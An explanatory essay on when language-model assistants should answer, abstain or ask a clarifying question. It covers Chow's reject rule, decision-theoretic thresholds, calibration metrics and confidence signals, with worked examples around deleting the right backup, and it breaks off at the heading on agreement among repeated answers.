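# When a language model should abstain or ask, judged by calibration and the value of information

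## Answering, abstaining and asking under uncertainty

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants built on these models often have too little information to answer a question or to act for a user, for example by sending a message or deleting a file. The model can then answer or act anyway, abstain, or ask. Abstaining means withholding the answer or action and saying so, for example with "I don't know". Asking means putting a question to the user or another source before doing anything else. Two bodies of theory bear on this choice. Selective prediction, which began in pattern recognition, has a system answer only when its confidence passes a threshold. Bayesian decision theory, which comes from statistics, values a question by how much the reply is expected to improve the decision that follows.

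### One request, two backups

Take a user who tells an assistant to delete "the old backup". Two backups fit. One dates from January and holds the laptop the user works on now; the other dates from March and holds a laptop the user has since replaced. "Old" could go with the copy or with the machine. The assistant puts 0.7 on January and 0.3 on March, and those two numbers are its belief: a probability distribution over what the user may want. (The word implies nothing about an inner life.)

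Deleting the right backup has a utility of 1, and deleting the wrong one has a utility of −4, since there may be no other copy. Doing nothing has a utility of 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 for the user's time and patience. Somebody has to choose these utilities, because the model's probabilities don't determine them. The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. For deleting January, that is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5.

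| Act | User meant January (0.7) | User meant March (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete January | 1 | −4 | −0.5 |
| Delete March | −4 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then delete the one the user names | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The user is more than twice as likely to have meant the January backup as the March one, but leaving both alone is still better than deleting January's, because at these stakes deletion is worthwhile only when the assistant's confidence is above 0.8. Asking is the best option if the user remembers which backup they meant and answers clearly.

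Evidence can change the 0.7 probability that the user meant January. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of seeing the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the file log shows that the user opened the January folder this morning, and the assistant puts the chance of that at 0.6 if the user meant January and 0.2 if they meant March. The products are 0.42 and 0.06, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.875 for January and 0.125 for March. Deleting January now has an expected utility of 0.375, more than doing nothing but less than asking.

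A reply from the user is evidence of the same kind. "The January one" is very likely if the user meant January and very unlikely otherwise, so it settles which one the user meant. "The old one, like I said" is about equally likely either way, so it leaves the belief at 0.7, and the assistant has lost 0.1 by asking without learning anything.

Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. It is the negative sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm. For the backups, this gives −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3) = 0.88 bits. An even split would give 1 bit, the maximum for two possibilities, and certainty would give 0. Checking the file log lowers the entropy to 0.54 bits.

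Entropy doesn't measure the stakes, though. If the user had said "delete one of the old backups, either will do", the assistant might still assign probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to the two deletions. The entropy would still be 0.88 bits, but nothing would be at risk. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to name an animal that lives in the desert. If there are N equally good answers and the model spreads its probability evenly, each gets 1/N. A method that treats low probability or varied answers as a sign of doubt will then indicate a lot of doubt, even though any of the answers would do.

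### What calibration does and doesn't give

The accuracy of an expected utility depends on the probabilities used to calculate it, so the model's confidence needs to be calibrated. Confidence is the model's probability, from 0 to 1, that its answer is right. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence are right. If the assistant handles a hundred requests like the one above, with 0.7 confidence in its favourite each time, the favourite should be right in about seventy. If it is right in only fifty, the assistant is overconfident, and the true average utility of deleting is −1.5 instead of −0.5. A single request is not enough to tell whether the assistant is calibrated.

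A calibrated model can still know very little. An assistant that tosses a coin between the two backups and reports 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated. Now imagine two better-informed assistants that each face a hundred such requests. Assistant A gives its preferred backup a probability of 0.7 every time and is right seventy times. Assistant B gives its preferred backup 0.9 in fifty requests and 0.5 in the other fifty, and is right 45 and 25 times respectively, also seventy in total. Both are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate, but they score differently if they can't ask. Deleting never has a positive expected score for A, so it always does nothing and ends with 0. B deletes in its fifty confident cases, gains an average of 0.5 in each, does nothing in the others and ends with 25.

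### Three sources of doubt

The right next step depends on why the model is uncertain, which can't be read from a confidence of 0.7 alone. The model may lack a fact. The request may be underspecified, leaving out something the right answer or action depends on. Or the question may have no answer anyone can find. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, lists example queries that fit each of these cases. One asks for the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, about whom a model may have seen little text. Another asks "What causes the symptoms?" without mentioning any symptoms. A third asks what the fastest form of transportation will be in 2050.

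Asking the user helps with the symptoms and the backups, because the user probably has the missing information. It doesn't help with Schlingensief if the user is asking because they don't know the answer. The model then needs another source, such as a search engine, and should abstain if it has none. Facts private to the user are an exception. Nobody can know what transport will be like in 2050, so the model can only abstain, perhaps adding a guess clearly marked as one.

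Even when a request is underspecified, asking the user may not help. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position* that the user may not know the missing detail either. A patient who hasn't had a blood test, for example, can't report its result.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, show how much the difference between a missing fact and a missing detail matters in practice. They used 1,832 real Google searches from the AmbigQA dataset, in which annotators had listed the possible readings of each question and the answer to each. For example, "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" could mean the singer on the record, Merry Clayton, or the one on tour, Lisa Fischer. They picked one reading as the user's and gave models first the original question, then an unambiguous version, to simulate a perfect clarifying exchange. Accuracy rose from 59.1%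 to 68.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but only from 33.1% to 33.7% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Only 58.5% of the questions were ambiguous, so the gains on those were roughly 16 points and 1 point.

The obvious explanation for Qwen's result is that a model that never learned who sang on tour can't make use of being told that the user meant the tour. Baan and colleagues raise another possibility, that a model can favour the most familiar reading so strongly that it ignores the clarification. In either case, asking the question would have taken the user's time and barely improved the answer.

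All this assumes that doubt registers as doubt in the first place. Goloburda and colleagues built 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one from which they had stripped so much context that nobody could answer it without asking back. On the stripped questions the five models they tested, GPT-4.1 among them, hardly ever asked. They settled on one reading and answered it. Repeated samples tended to settle on the same reading, so measures of uncertainty came out lower than on questions that the models simply got wrong. (None of the five was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before answering.)

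This is a problem for the backups example, where the hard part is noticing that there are two readings. An assistant that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has already noticed. One that takes "old" to mean "oldest" and assigns January a probability of 0.98 will delete without asking, and no rule triggered by low confidence will stop it.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models can tell faulty questions from questions beyond their own abilities. They gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions and had them either answer or attribute their uncertainty to the question ("data uncertain") or to their own limits ("model uncertain"). They scored each label with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a model catches most of the true cases with few false alarms. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 at identifying faulty questions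 and 29.0 at identifying its own gaps. On mathematics, one large Qwen3 model scored 84.8 at identifying its own limits, but its reasoning variant scored 0.0. Ren and colleagues suspect that reasoning training teaches models to assume every problem has a solution, so they attribute their failures to the question.

Their "data uncertain" label also covers two cases that call for different behaviour. In the knowledge half of the test, the faulty questions are ones that people had judged unanswerable, while in the mathematics half they are problems with a premise removed, and a user could supply that premise. An assistant that has correctly concluded "data uncertain" therefore still can't tell whether to ask or to give up. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses finer categories, separating unknown answers, underspecification, false premises, subjective questions and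 outdated information. Of these, underspecification is the natural case for asking the user, while a search may supply the missing fact when information is outdated.

Some evidence suggests that a model's internal states carry part of this distinction. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to identify unanswerable questions. The probes transferred well between datasets whose questions were unanswerable for the same reason. For mathematics problems with missing information, a probe had a 0.77 to 0.97 chance of ranking a random unanswerable problem above a random answerable one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The evidence is weaker for conversations. Probes trained on single questions failed to detect when a user had given enough information, and probes trained on conversations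 did no better than a classifier that only looked at which words occurred.

Much of the literature instead divides uncertainty into epistemic, which more knowledge would reduce, and aleatoric, which nothing would. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that this division stops making sense once a system can ask questions. Training data can't reveal which backup this user has in mind, so the 0.3 probability on March looks irreducible, but asking the user would remove it. They write the probability of a response as an average over the tasks the user might have in mind, each weighted by how likely it is given the conversation. A better model may know exactly what to do for every task and still not know which one the user means. They therefore claim that underspecification can't be "trained away". That seems right for the backups, although a model that has seen more people talk about backups would presumably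 guess better. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) applies their category of underspecification to models that carry out tasks, and warns that such systems tend to be overconfident, which undermines the signals that should trigger a question.

### Refusals on grounds of values

"Abstention" often includes refusals made for reasons other than doubt. Wen and colleagues define it as refusing to answer, and describe the decision with three scores between 0 and 1: how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response agree with human values. The system refuses outright if any score is 0 and answers in full if all are 1. For cases in between, the designer picks a rule for combining the scores. Suppose the January backup belongs to a colleague who never agreed to its deletion. The assistant may be certain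 which backup the user means and still decline to delete it. Neither more confidence nor asking which backup would change that, so selective prediction and weighing whether a question is worth asking are of little help with refusals of this kind.

The survey also treats asking as something that may follow an abstention. In the backup example the two compete directly, 0.9 against 0.

### Where the two theories come from

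The theory of asking began with the design of experiments. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built on Claude Shannon's work on information to measure how much we learn from an experiment when the aim is to learn about the world rather than to make a decision. His measure led to expected information gain, the average reduction in entropy from the answer to a question.

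*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) sets out a method for people who have a decision to make. They list the possible acts, the possible states of the world, and the available experiments with their possible outcomes, then assign utilities and probabilities. In the backup example, the acts are the two deletions and doing nothing, the states are the two things the user may have meant, and the experiment is asking which one they meant. To judge an experiment before running it, the decision-maker works out the best act after each possible outcome and averages the resulting expected utilities. Calculating the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the final decision that an answer would bring, uses this average. Ronald Howard wrote a paper on the value of information in 1966.

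Raiffa and Schlaifer acknowledged that the lists themselves come from intuition. This is a serious gap for a language model, since the user may have meant a third backup on another disk, which a calculation over two candidates would not find. They also scorned cut-offs chosen by habit, and compared statisticians' reverence for the 5% and 95% levels to superstition about the number 13.

The theory of abstaining came from character recognition. Chow (1957) treated the task as a decision problem and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. In 1970 he worked out how the error rate and the rejection rate trade off against each other. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with the cost-based model of rejection, though the 1957 paper already included the weights. Chow's machine could read an unclear letter or reject it, but it could not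 ask the writer what the letter was.

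## The threshold rule for abstaining

A model that can't ask is in the same position as Chow's machine, which could only answer or abstain. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses the penalty λ. If the model is calibrated, an answer given with confidence c is right with probability c and wrong with probability 1 − c. The expected value of answering is then

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−λ) = c − λ(1 − c).

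Answering is worthwhile when this is at least 0, the value of abstaining. Multiplying out gives c + λc − λ ≥ 0, or c(1 + λ) ≥ λ. Dividing by 1 + λ gives the rule:

answer only if c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns (λ = 1), the threshold is 0.5. In the backups example, λ = 4, so the threshold is 0.8, the level the assistant needed before deleting anything. With λ = 99, it is 0.99. With no penalty (λ = 0), it is 0, so a model graded only on its number of right answers should guess every time.

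*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for language models and shows that the expected loss from breaking the rule is (1 + λ) times the distance between the confidence and the threshold. For deleting January's backup at 0.7 confidence, the expected loss is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, as before. With λ = 99, answering at 0.1 below the threshold has an expected loss of 10, ten times the reward for a right answer.

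The same rule appears on other scoring scales. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studies prompts that set the score at 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. Answering then has the higher expected score when c is above t, which corresponds to a penalty of λ = t/(1 − t). A score of 0.75 for abstaining is equivalent to a penalty of 3.

### Chow's reject rule

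Chow's rule applies to a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the letters of the alphabet. The classifier calculates the probability of each class given the input and picks the most probable one, but rejects the input if that probability is below a threshold T. In *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, Hellman and Raviv (1970) state the rule for two classes and note that the best threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. With two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a threshold below 0.5 would never lead to a rejection. For the same reason, if λ is below 1, an assistant choosing between two backups should always delete the one it thinks is more likely to be the right one to delete.

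Chow proved that his rule gives the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are exact. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) explain that the probability of the chosen class is the probability of being right, so the rule rejects the inputs most likely to be misclassified. If a different rule answered an input with a probability of 0.6 and rejected one with a probability of 0.9, swapping the two would leave the number of answers unchanged and lower the expected number of errors by 0.3. Such swaps keep helping until every answered input has at least as high a probability as every rejected one, which is how a threshold divides them.

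Exact probabilities also make it possible to predict the error rate without knowing the right answers, by averaging 1 − c over the inputs the classifier answers. Hellman and Raviv derive a limit on rejections in a similar way. Every rejected input had more than a 1 − T chance of being an error, so the rejection rate can't exceed the error rate without rejections divided by 1 − T. A classifier that gets 5% wrong when it answers everything will reject at most 25% of inputs at a threshold of 0.8. (At 0.99 the limit comes to 500%, which rules nothing out.)

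### When the probabilities are wrong

In practice, a classifier has only estimates of these probabilities. Fumera and colleagues show that errors in the estimates can prevent any single threshold from achieving the best trade-off. In their example, two classes overlap, and the estimates there are too high for one class and too low for the other. A single threshold then accepts some inputs from the first class that it should reject and rejects some from the second that it should accept. Raising the threshold to prevent the wrong acceptances causes more wrong rejections.

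Something like this could happen with the backups. Suppose that when the assistant takes "old" to describe the copy, it reports 0.85 but is right only 75% of the time. When it takes "old" to describe the machine, it reports 0.75 but is right 85% of the time. With a threshold of 0.8, it acts on the first reading and holds back on the second, which is the reverse of what it should do. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would let it act on the second reading, but it would still act on the first.

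As a remedy, Fumera and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each class. They proved that, for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single threshold, but this is a weak guarantee because the class thresholds can all be equal. They also tested the method on 10,944 pixels from remote-sensing images of English farmland, with five classes such as carrots and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy with both classifiers they tested, at rejection rates of up to 20%. However, they set the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can overfit the test set more than one can, so the real advantage may be smaller.

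### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions (f, g). For an input x, f(x) is the answer and g(x) is the probability that the system gives it instead of abstaining. Under a threshold rule, g(x) is 1 when the confidence reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the average of g(x) over all inputs, or the share that the system answers. Selective risk is the average of the loss times g(x), divided by the coverage. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one 0, selective risk is the error rate among the answered inputs.

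A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage. You can draw one by sorting the answers from most to least confident, accepting them one at a time, and calculating the error rate among those accepted so far. The table shows these error rates for ten invented answers.

| Confidence | Result | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% |
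| 0.92 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.90 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.85 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.80 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.70 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 0.60 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 0.40 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

The curve stays at zero up to 30% coverage, jumps when the wrong answer with confidence 0.90 is included, and ends at 40%, which is the error rate when the model never abstains. With λ = 4, the model answers the first six questions, gets five right and one wrong, and scores 5 − 4 = 1. Answering all ten would score 6 − 16 = −10.

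The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) reduces the curve to one number. Here it is the average of the ten risks, 0.19. Accepting the answers in random order would give 0.40 on average, and a perfect order, with all four wrong answers last, would give 0.11. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* interprets the area as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is drawn at random. That is a strange way to choose coverage, and the average is of little use to a designer who will only run a system at 90% coverage. AURC also depends on both how well confidence ranks the answers and how accurate the answers are, so a model that is rarely wrong gets a low AURC in any order.

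AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it depends only on the order of the confidences. The six right and four wrong answers above make 24 right-wrong pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

El-Yaniv and Wiener focused on the zero-risk end of the curve. They assumed that the labels contain no noise and that one of the candidate classifiers is perfect. The best way to guarantee no errors is then to answer only when all the candidates that fit the training data agree. This rule doesn't use a confidence threshold. With a finite number of candidates, the share of inputs it rejects shrinks towards zero as the training data grows, but with infinitely many, in some cases it has to reject every input.

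### A price for errors or a limit on them

To use the threshold λ/(1 + λ), someone has to decide how heavily to penalize errors. That can be difficult, for instance when errors harm patients and abstentions take up doctors' time. A designer may find it easier to set a limit on selective risk, such as 2%, and maximize coverage within it. The designer could also fix the coverage, perhaps because staff can handle only a tenth of the questions, and minimize the risk.

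*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* proves that all three problems have solutions of the same form. The system picks the best answer to each question, then accepts that answer only if its individual risk is below a cut-off. If errors carry a penalty, the penalty alone determines the cut-off. With a limit on risk or a fixed coverage, the cut-off also depends on which questions people ask.

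Suppose a calibrated assistant receives 100 deletion requests, with a confidence of 0.98 in half of them and 0.7 in the rest. At λ = 4 it carries out only the first fifty. If the designer instead limits the selective risk to 20%, it can carry out all 100, because the expected error rate is (1 + 15)/100 = 16%. The easy requests bring down the average, but a user with a hard request still faces a 30% chance that the assistant deletes the wrong backup. A limit on average risk never excludes a request whose own risk is within the limit, and it may allow requests that are much riskier.

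The best policy may also involve random choice. If the limit on the error rate is 10%, the assistant can carry out the fifty easy requests and twenty of the hard ones, for an expected 1 + 6 = 7 errors in 70. The fifty hard requests all have the same confidence, so the optimal rule is to carry out each of them with a probability of 0.4. Random choice is never necessary if there is a penalty for each error instead of a limit on the error rate.

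### Calibration and ranking

With a fixed penalty, the model compares its confidence with a number that comes from outside, so the confidence has to be calibrated. With a fixed coverage, only the ranking matters: to answer 60% of questions, the system takes the 60% with the highest scores, whatever the scores are. A limit on risk also needs a good ranking, plus a set of marked answers to find where the limit falls. (Guaranteeing that the limit will hold on new questions takes further statistical work.)

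Suppose the model exaggerates its confidence in the ten answers by moving each value halfway to 1, so that 0.98 becomes 0.99, 0.60 becomes 0.80 and 0.40 becomes 0.70. The order of the answers, the curve, the AURC and the six questions it would answer at 60% coverage all stay the same. But at λ = 4 it now answers eight questions, two of them wrongly, and scores 6 − 8 = −2 instead of 1. Doubling each exaggerated confidence and subtracting 1 restores the original values. This rescaling is monotone, meaning that it never places a lower confidence above a higher one. No monotone rescaling can move the wrong answer at 0.90 below the right answers at 0.85 and 0.80.

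Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, measured both effects with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, and the system released an answer only if its confidence score passed a threshold t. A right answer earned 1 − t points and a wrong one lost t, so the average score equals coverage times the difference between the accuracy of the released answers and t. The results below are for three scores and are averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, except for selective risk, which pools the answers from both thresholds.

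| Confidence score | AUROC | Coverage | Selective risk | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own, raw | 0.779 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| Model's own, rescaled | 0.779 | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Learned selector, rescaled | 0.852 | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

Rescaling on 500 separate questions made the average score positive without changing the AUROC. The system then released only two of the 2,000 answers at the 0.85 threshold, which shows how poorly the original confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The learned selector is a version of the model trained on 8,000 of its own answers, each marked right or wrong. It ranked answers better and released about a fifth of them at the same threshold. Rescaling the original score with those 8,000 marks brought no improvement, so the gain came from the new ranking and not from the extra data alone. The automatic marking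 rejected some correct answers. A partial human review corrected 40 marks across the study's two datasets, and the selector kept its lead on TriviaQA after the corrections.

On the other dataset, NQ-Open, the selector again ranked answers better than the original score, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648. But both methods scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have been better. Terven and colleagues had fitted the rescaling on TriviaQA and reused it unchanged. Moon found a similar problem with smaller open models. At t = 0.75, a threshold on confidence rescaled on TriviaQA did worse on the PopQA dataset than a prompt that told the model to answer or say "I abstain". A rescaling corrects confidence for the kind of questions it was fitted on. On other kinds, the threshold can let through too many wrong answers, each of which incurs the fixed penalty.

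Temperature scaling, a popular correction, can occasionally change the ranking of questions by confidence. It divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with two three-option questions. The model's probabilities are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 on the first and 0.51, 0.46 and 0.03 on the second. At a temperature of 3, the top probabilities become 0.41 and 0.43, so the second question overtakes the first. Such swaps require a particular pattern in the probabilities of the remaining options, and they usually have little effect on selective prediction.

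### The gap between real and ideal selectors

Rabanser and Papernot compare a selective classifier with an ideal one that gives the same answers but accepts all the right ones before any wrong ones. If 60% of the answers are right, the ideal classifier makes no errors up to 60% coverage, and beyond that its accuracy is 60% divided by the coverage. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the two classifiers at a given coverage. For the ten answers above, the gap is 17 points at 60% coverage, where one of the six accepted answers is wrong. At 80% coverage it is zero, because both classifiers accept two wrong answers among the eight.

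They trace the gap to five sources. The first is noise that no classifier could remove, as when two users say "the old backup" in identical circumstances and mean different things. The second is approximation error, where a more capable model would have answered correctly. The third is ranking error, which comes from choosing the wrong answers to accept. The fourth is statistical error, which comes from measuring on a limited sample and shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many test questions. The fifth covers practical problems such as incomplete training or a change in the questions after deployment.

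The five terms add up to an upper bound on the gap, so they aren't shares of it. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact; a larger model, for instance, may reduce both approximation and ranking error. The formula for approximation error is also doubtful. It compares the classifier's chance of being right with the probability of one particular label, so it isn't zero even for a perfect classifier. The list is more useful for identifying a selector's faults than for calculating how much each one contributes.

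Rabanser and Papernot experimented mostly with image classifiers, but they also tested Gemma 3, a family of open-weight language models, on multiple-choice questions. They measured the area of the gap over all coverages, which is the AURC minus its ideal value. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the area fell from 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter model to 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter one. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. They attribute this difference to irreducible noise. However, they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, which could also pick out questions that are merely hard for a model of this size.

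Temperature scaling improved the smaller model's calibration but did not change the gap. Averaging the outputs of five separately fine-tuned copies of the model improved both, though it required running all five for every question.

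## How a model's confidence is measured

The threshold rule needs a confidence for every answer, which a language model doesn't supply automatically. A developer can take it from the probabilities of the answer's words, the model's judgment of whether its answer is correct, the confidence it states, the agreement among repeated answers, or the model's internal activations. Any of these may give a usable ranking of answers, a usable probability that an answer is correct, both, or neither.

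### Two scores for confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. You sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. For example, you can split the ten invented answers from the risk-coverage table into two bins at 0.8. The six answers at or above 0.8 have an average confidence of 0.90 and five are right, a gap of 0.07. The other four have an average confidence of 0.56 and one is right, a gap of 0.31. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.31, or about 0.165. The choice of bins can change the ECE, so values from studies that bin differently aren't strictly comparable.

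The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The right answer at 0.98 adds 0.0004 to the sum, while the wrong one at 0.90 adds 0.81. The average over all ten is 0.199. A model gets its best expected Brier score by reporting its true chance of being right, so researchers also use the score as a training reward.

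Suppose the model instead reports 0.6, its overall accuracy, for every answer. Its ECE falls to a perfect 0, but its AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.5 and its Brier score worsens to 0.24. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes an estimator with the opposite problem. It assigns 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one, so its ECE is 0.25, yet any threshold between those two values separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a signal helps a model decide when to abstain.

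### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string. The model already computes these probabilities as it writes, but some developers don't expose them.

The method works best when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that their largest pretrained model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on lettered options across a wide range of tests. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made the model less accurate and less well calibrated.

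Each extra token in an answer lowers the product of the token probabilities. Longer answers can also be worded in more ways, so a model that is sure the answer is Paris may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Subramani and colleagues found that raw probabilities were too high on MMLU, where the answer is one letter, and too low on tool calls (structured commands to other software) and summaries, which run to many tokens.

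The standard correction for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant T. The model then converts the scores to probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. If there are two options and their scores differ by 3, the higher-scoring option gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.95 at T = 1 and 1/(1 + e⁻¹·²) = 0.77 at T = 2.5. The developer picks the T that makes the right answers in a held-out set most probable. Scaling doesn't change which option ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compared several corrections and found that temperature scaling was the simplest and often the most effective. But a single T can't correct a model that is overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another.

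Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering. If it writes "therefore the answer should be C" and then answers, the probability of the token C mostly reflects that sentence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had planned to test token probabilities against correctness, but for this reason they did not use that analysis as their main measure. Token probabilities are usable as probabilities for short, fixed choices, though they often need rescaling. For free text they can at best rank answers, and how well they do so depends on how the token probabilities are combined.

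### Asking whether the answer is true

Checking an answer may be easier than producing one. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer with two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). Computing it takes a second, short pass through the model. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before it judges one of them takes more compute, but helped on short-answer tasks.

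P(True) stayed close to 0.5 and was poorly calibrated with no examples in the prompt, but was reasonably calibrated with twenty. Models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately than their own, perhaps because a model's own mistakes look plausible to it.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked whether the second pass is worth the extra computation. He tested five small open models on two multiple-choice sets: ARC-Challenge, with difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, with questions that invite common misconceptions. The models scored the text of each option by averaging or summing the log probabilities of its tokens. The table shows AUROCs for two of the models.

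| Model and test | Average token score | Summed token score | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On ARC-Challenge, P(True) let Qwen-7B answer 46% of the questions with an error rate of at most 10%, against 33% for the summed score, which needs no second pass. On TruthfulQA, with the same error limit, P(True) let it answer only 0.3%, against 12% for the summed score. A plausible explanation is that a model that has picked a misconception will also judge it true. Phalod suggests something similar but notes that the two tests also differ in other ways. The DeepSeek model got 28% of ARC-Challenge right, which is close to chance. The format gave it no room to reason, so its answers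 may have differed too little in reliability for a confidence score to rank them.

The wording of the P(True) prompt mattered on TruthfulQA, where a smaller Qwen model's AUROC was 0.620 with one prompt and 0.548 with another. In some settings, P(True) improved the ranking but worsened the Brier score or ECE. It can rank answers well on some tasks, but a developer has to test it on the task in question and should rescale it before using it in the threshold formula.

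### Verbal confidence

You can also ask the model how sure it is. Verbal confidence uses a few tokens and works with any model, including those whose token probabilities are hidden.

Michael and colleagues asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 for a probability with each answer. The stated probabilities averaged 88%, while 79% of the answers were right. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists have also found in people and call the hard-easy effect. To vary difficulty alone, the researchers had the models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They took the true chances from US life tables. The models' stated confidence rose with the margin, but by less than the true chance did. For a margin of one year, they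 stated 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%. For twenty years, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

On this test the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. Their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. The chat models also rounded more, and 91% of their figures were multiples of 5%. These results are encouraging for reasoning models, but the test is lenient because a model can use statistics to work out the uncertainty about when people die, without any information about the gaps in its own memory. On logic problems from a law school admission test, where the models averaged 58.6%, they tended to be overconfident.

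The confidence a model expresses depends heavily on how it is asked. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been unsure. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, in 27% when it could abstain, and in 80% when it had to choose a number, usually by picking the top of a five-point scale. A system that abstained only when that number fell below a threshold would hardly ever abstain.

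A reasoning model's stated confidence also depends on when it is asked for. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before the reasoning is about whether the model can solve the question, while confidence stated afterwards is about whether its particular answer is right. The later estimate draws on more information, but the reasoning may inflate it. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that as reasoning gets longer it becomes more self-consistent, which raises the model's reported confidence whether or not the answer is right. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that all the models it tested were overconfident. Suppressing particular word sequences in the reasoning improved their calibration, which suggests that part of their confidence came from the wording rather than the answer.

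A model's stated confidence usually gives some indication of which of its answers are more likely to be correct. The best result came from reasoning models on the lifespan test, whose stated confidence was close to a usable probability. On a new task, the stated figure is better treated as a score that still has to be rescaled into a probability.

### Agreement among repeated answers

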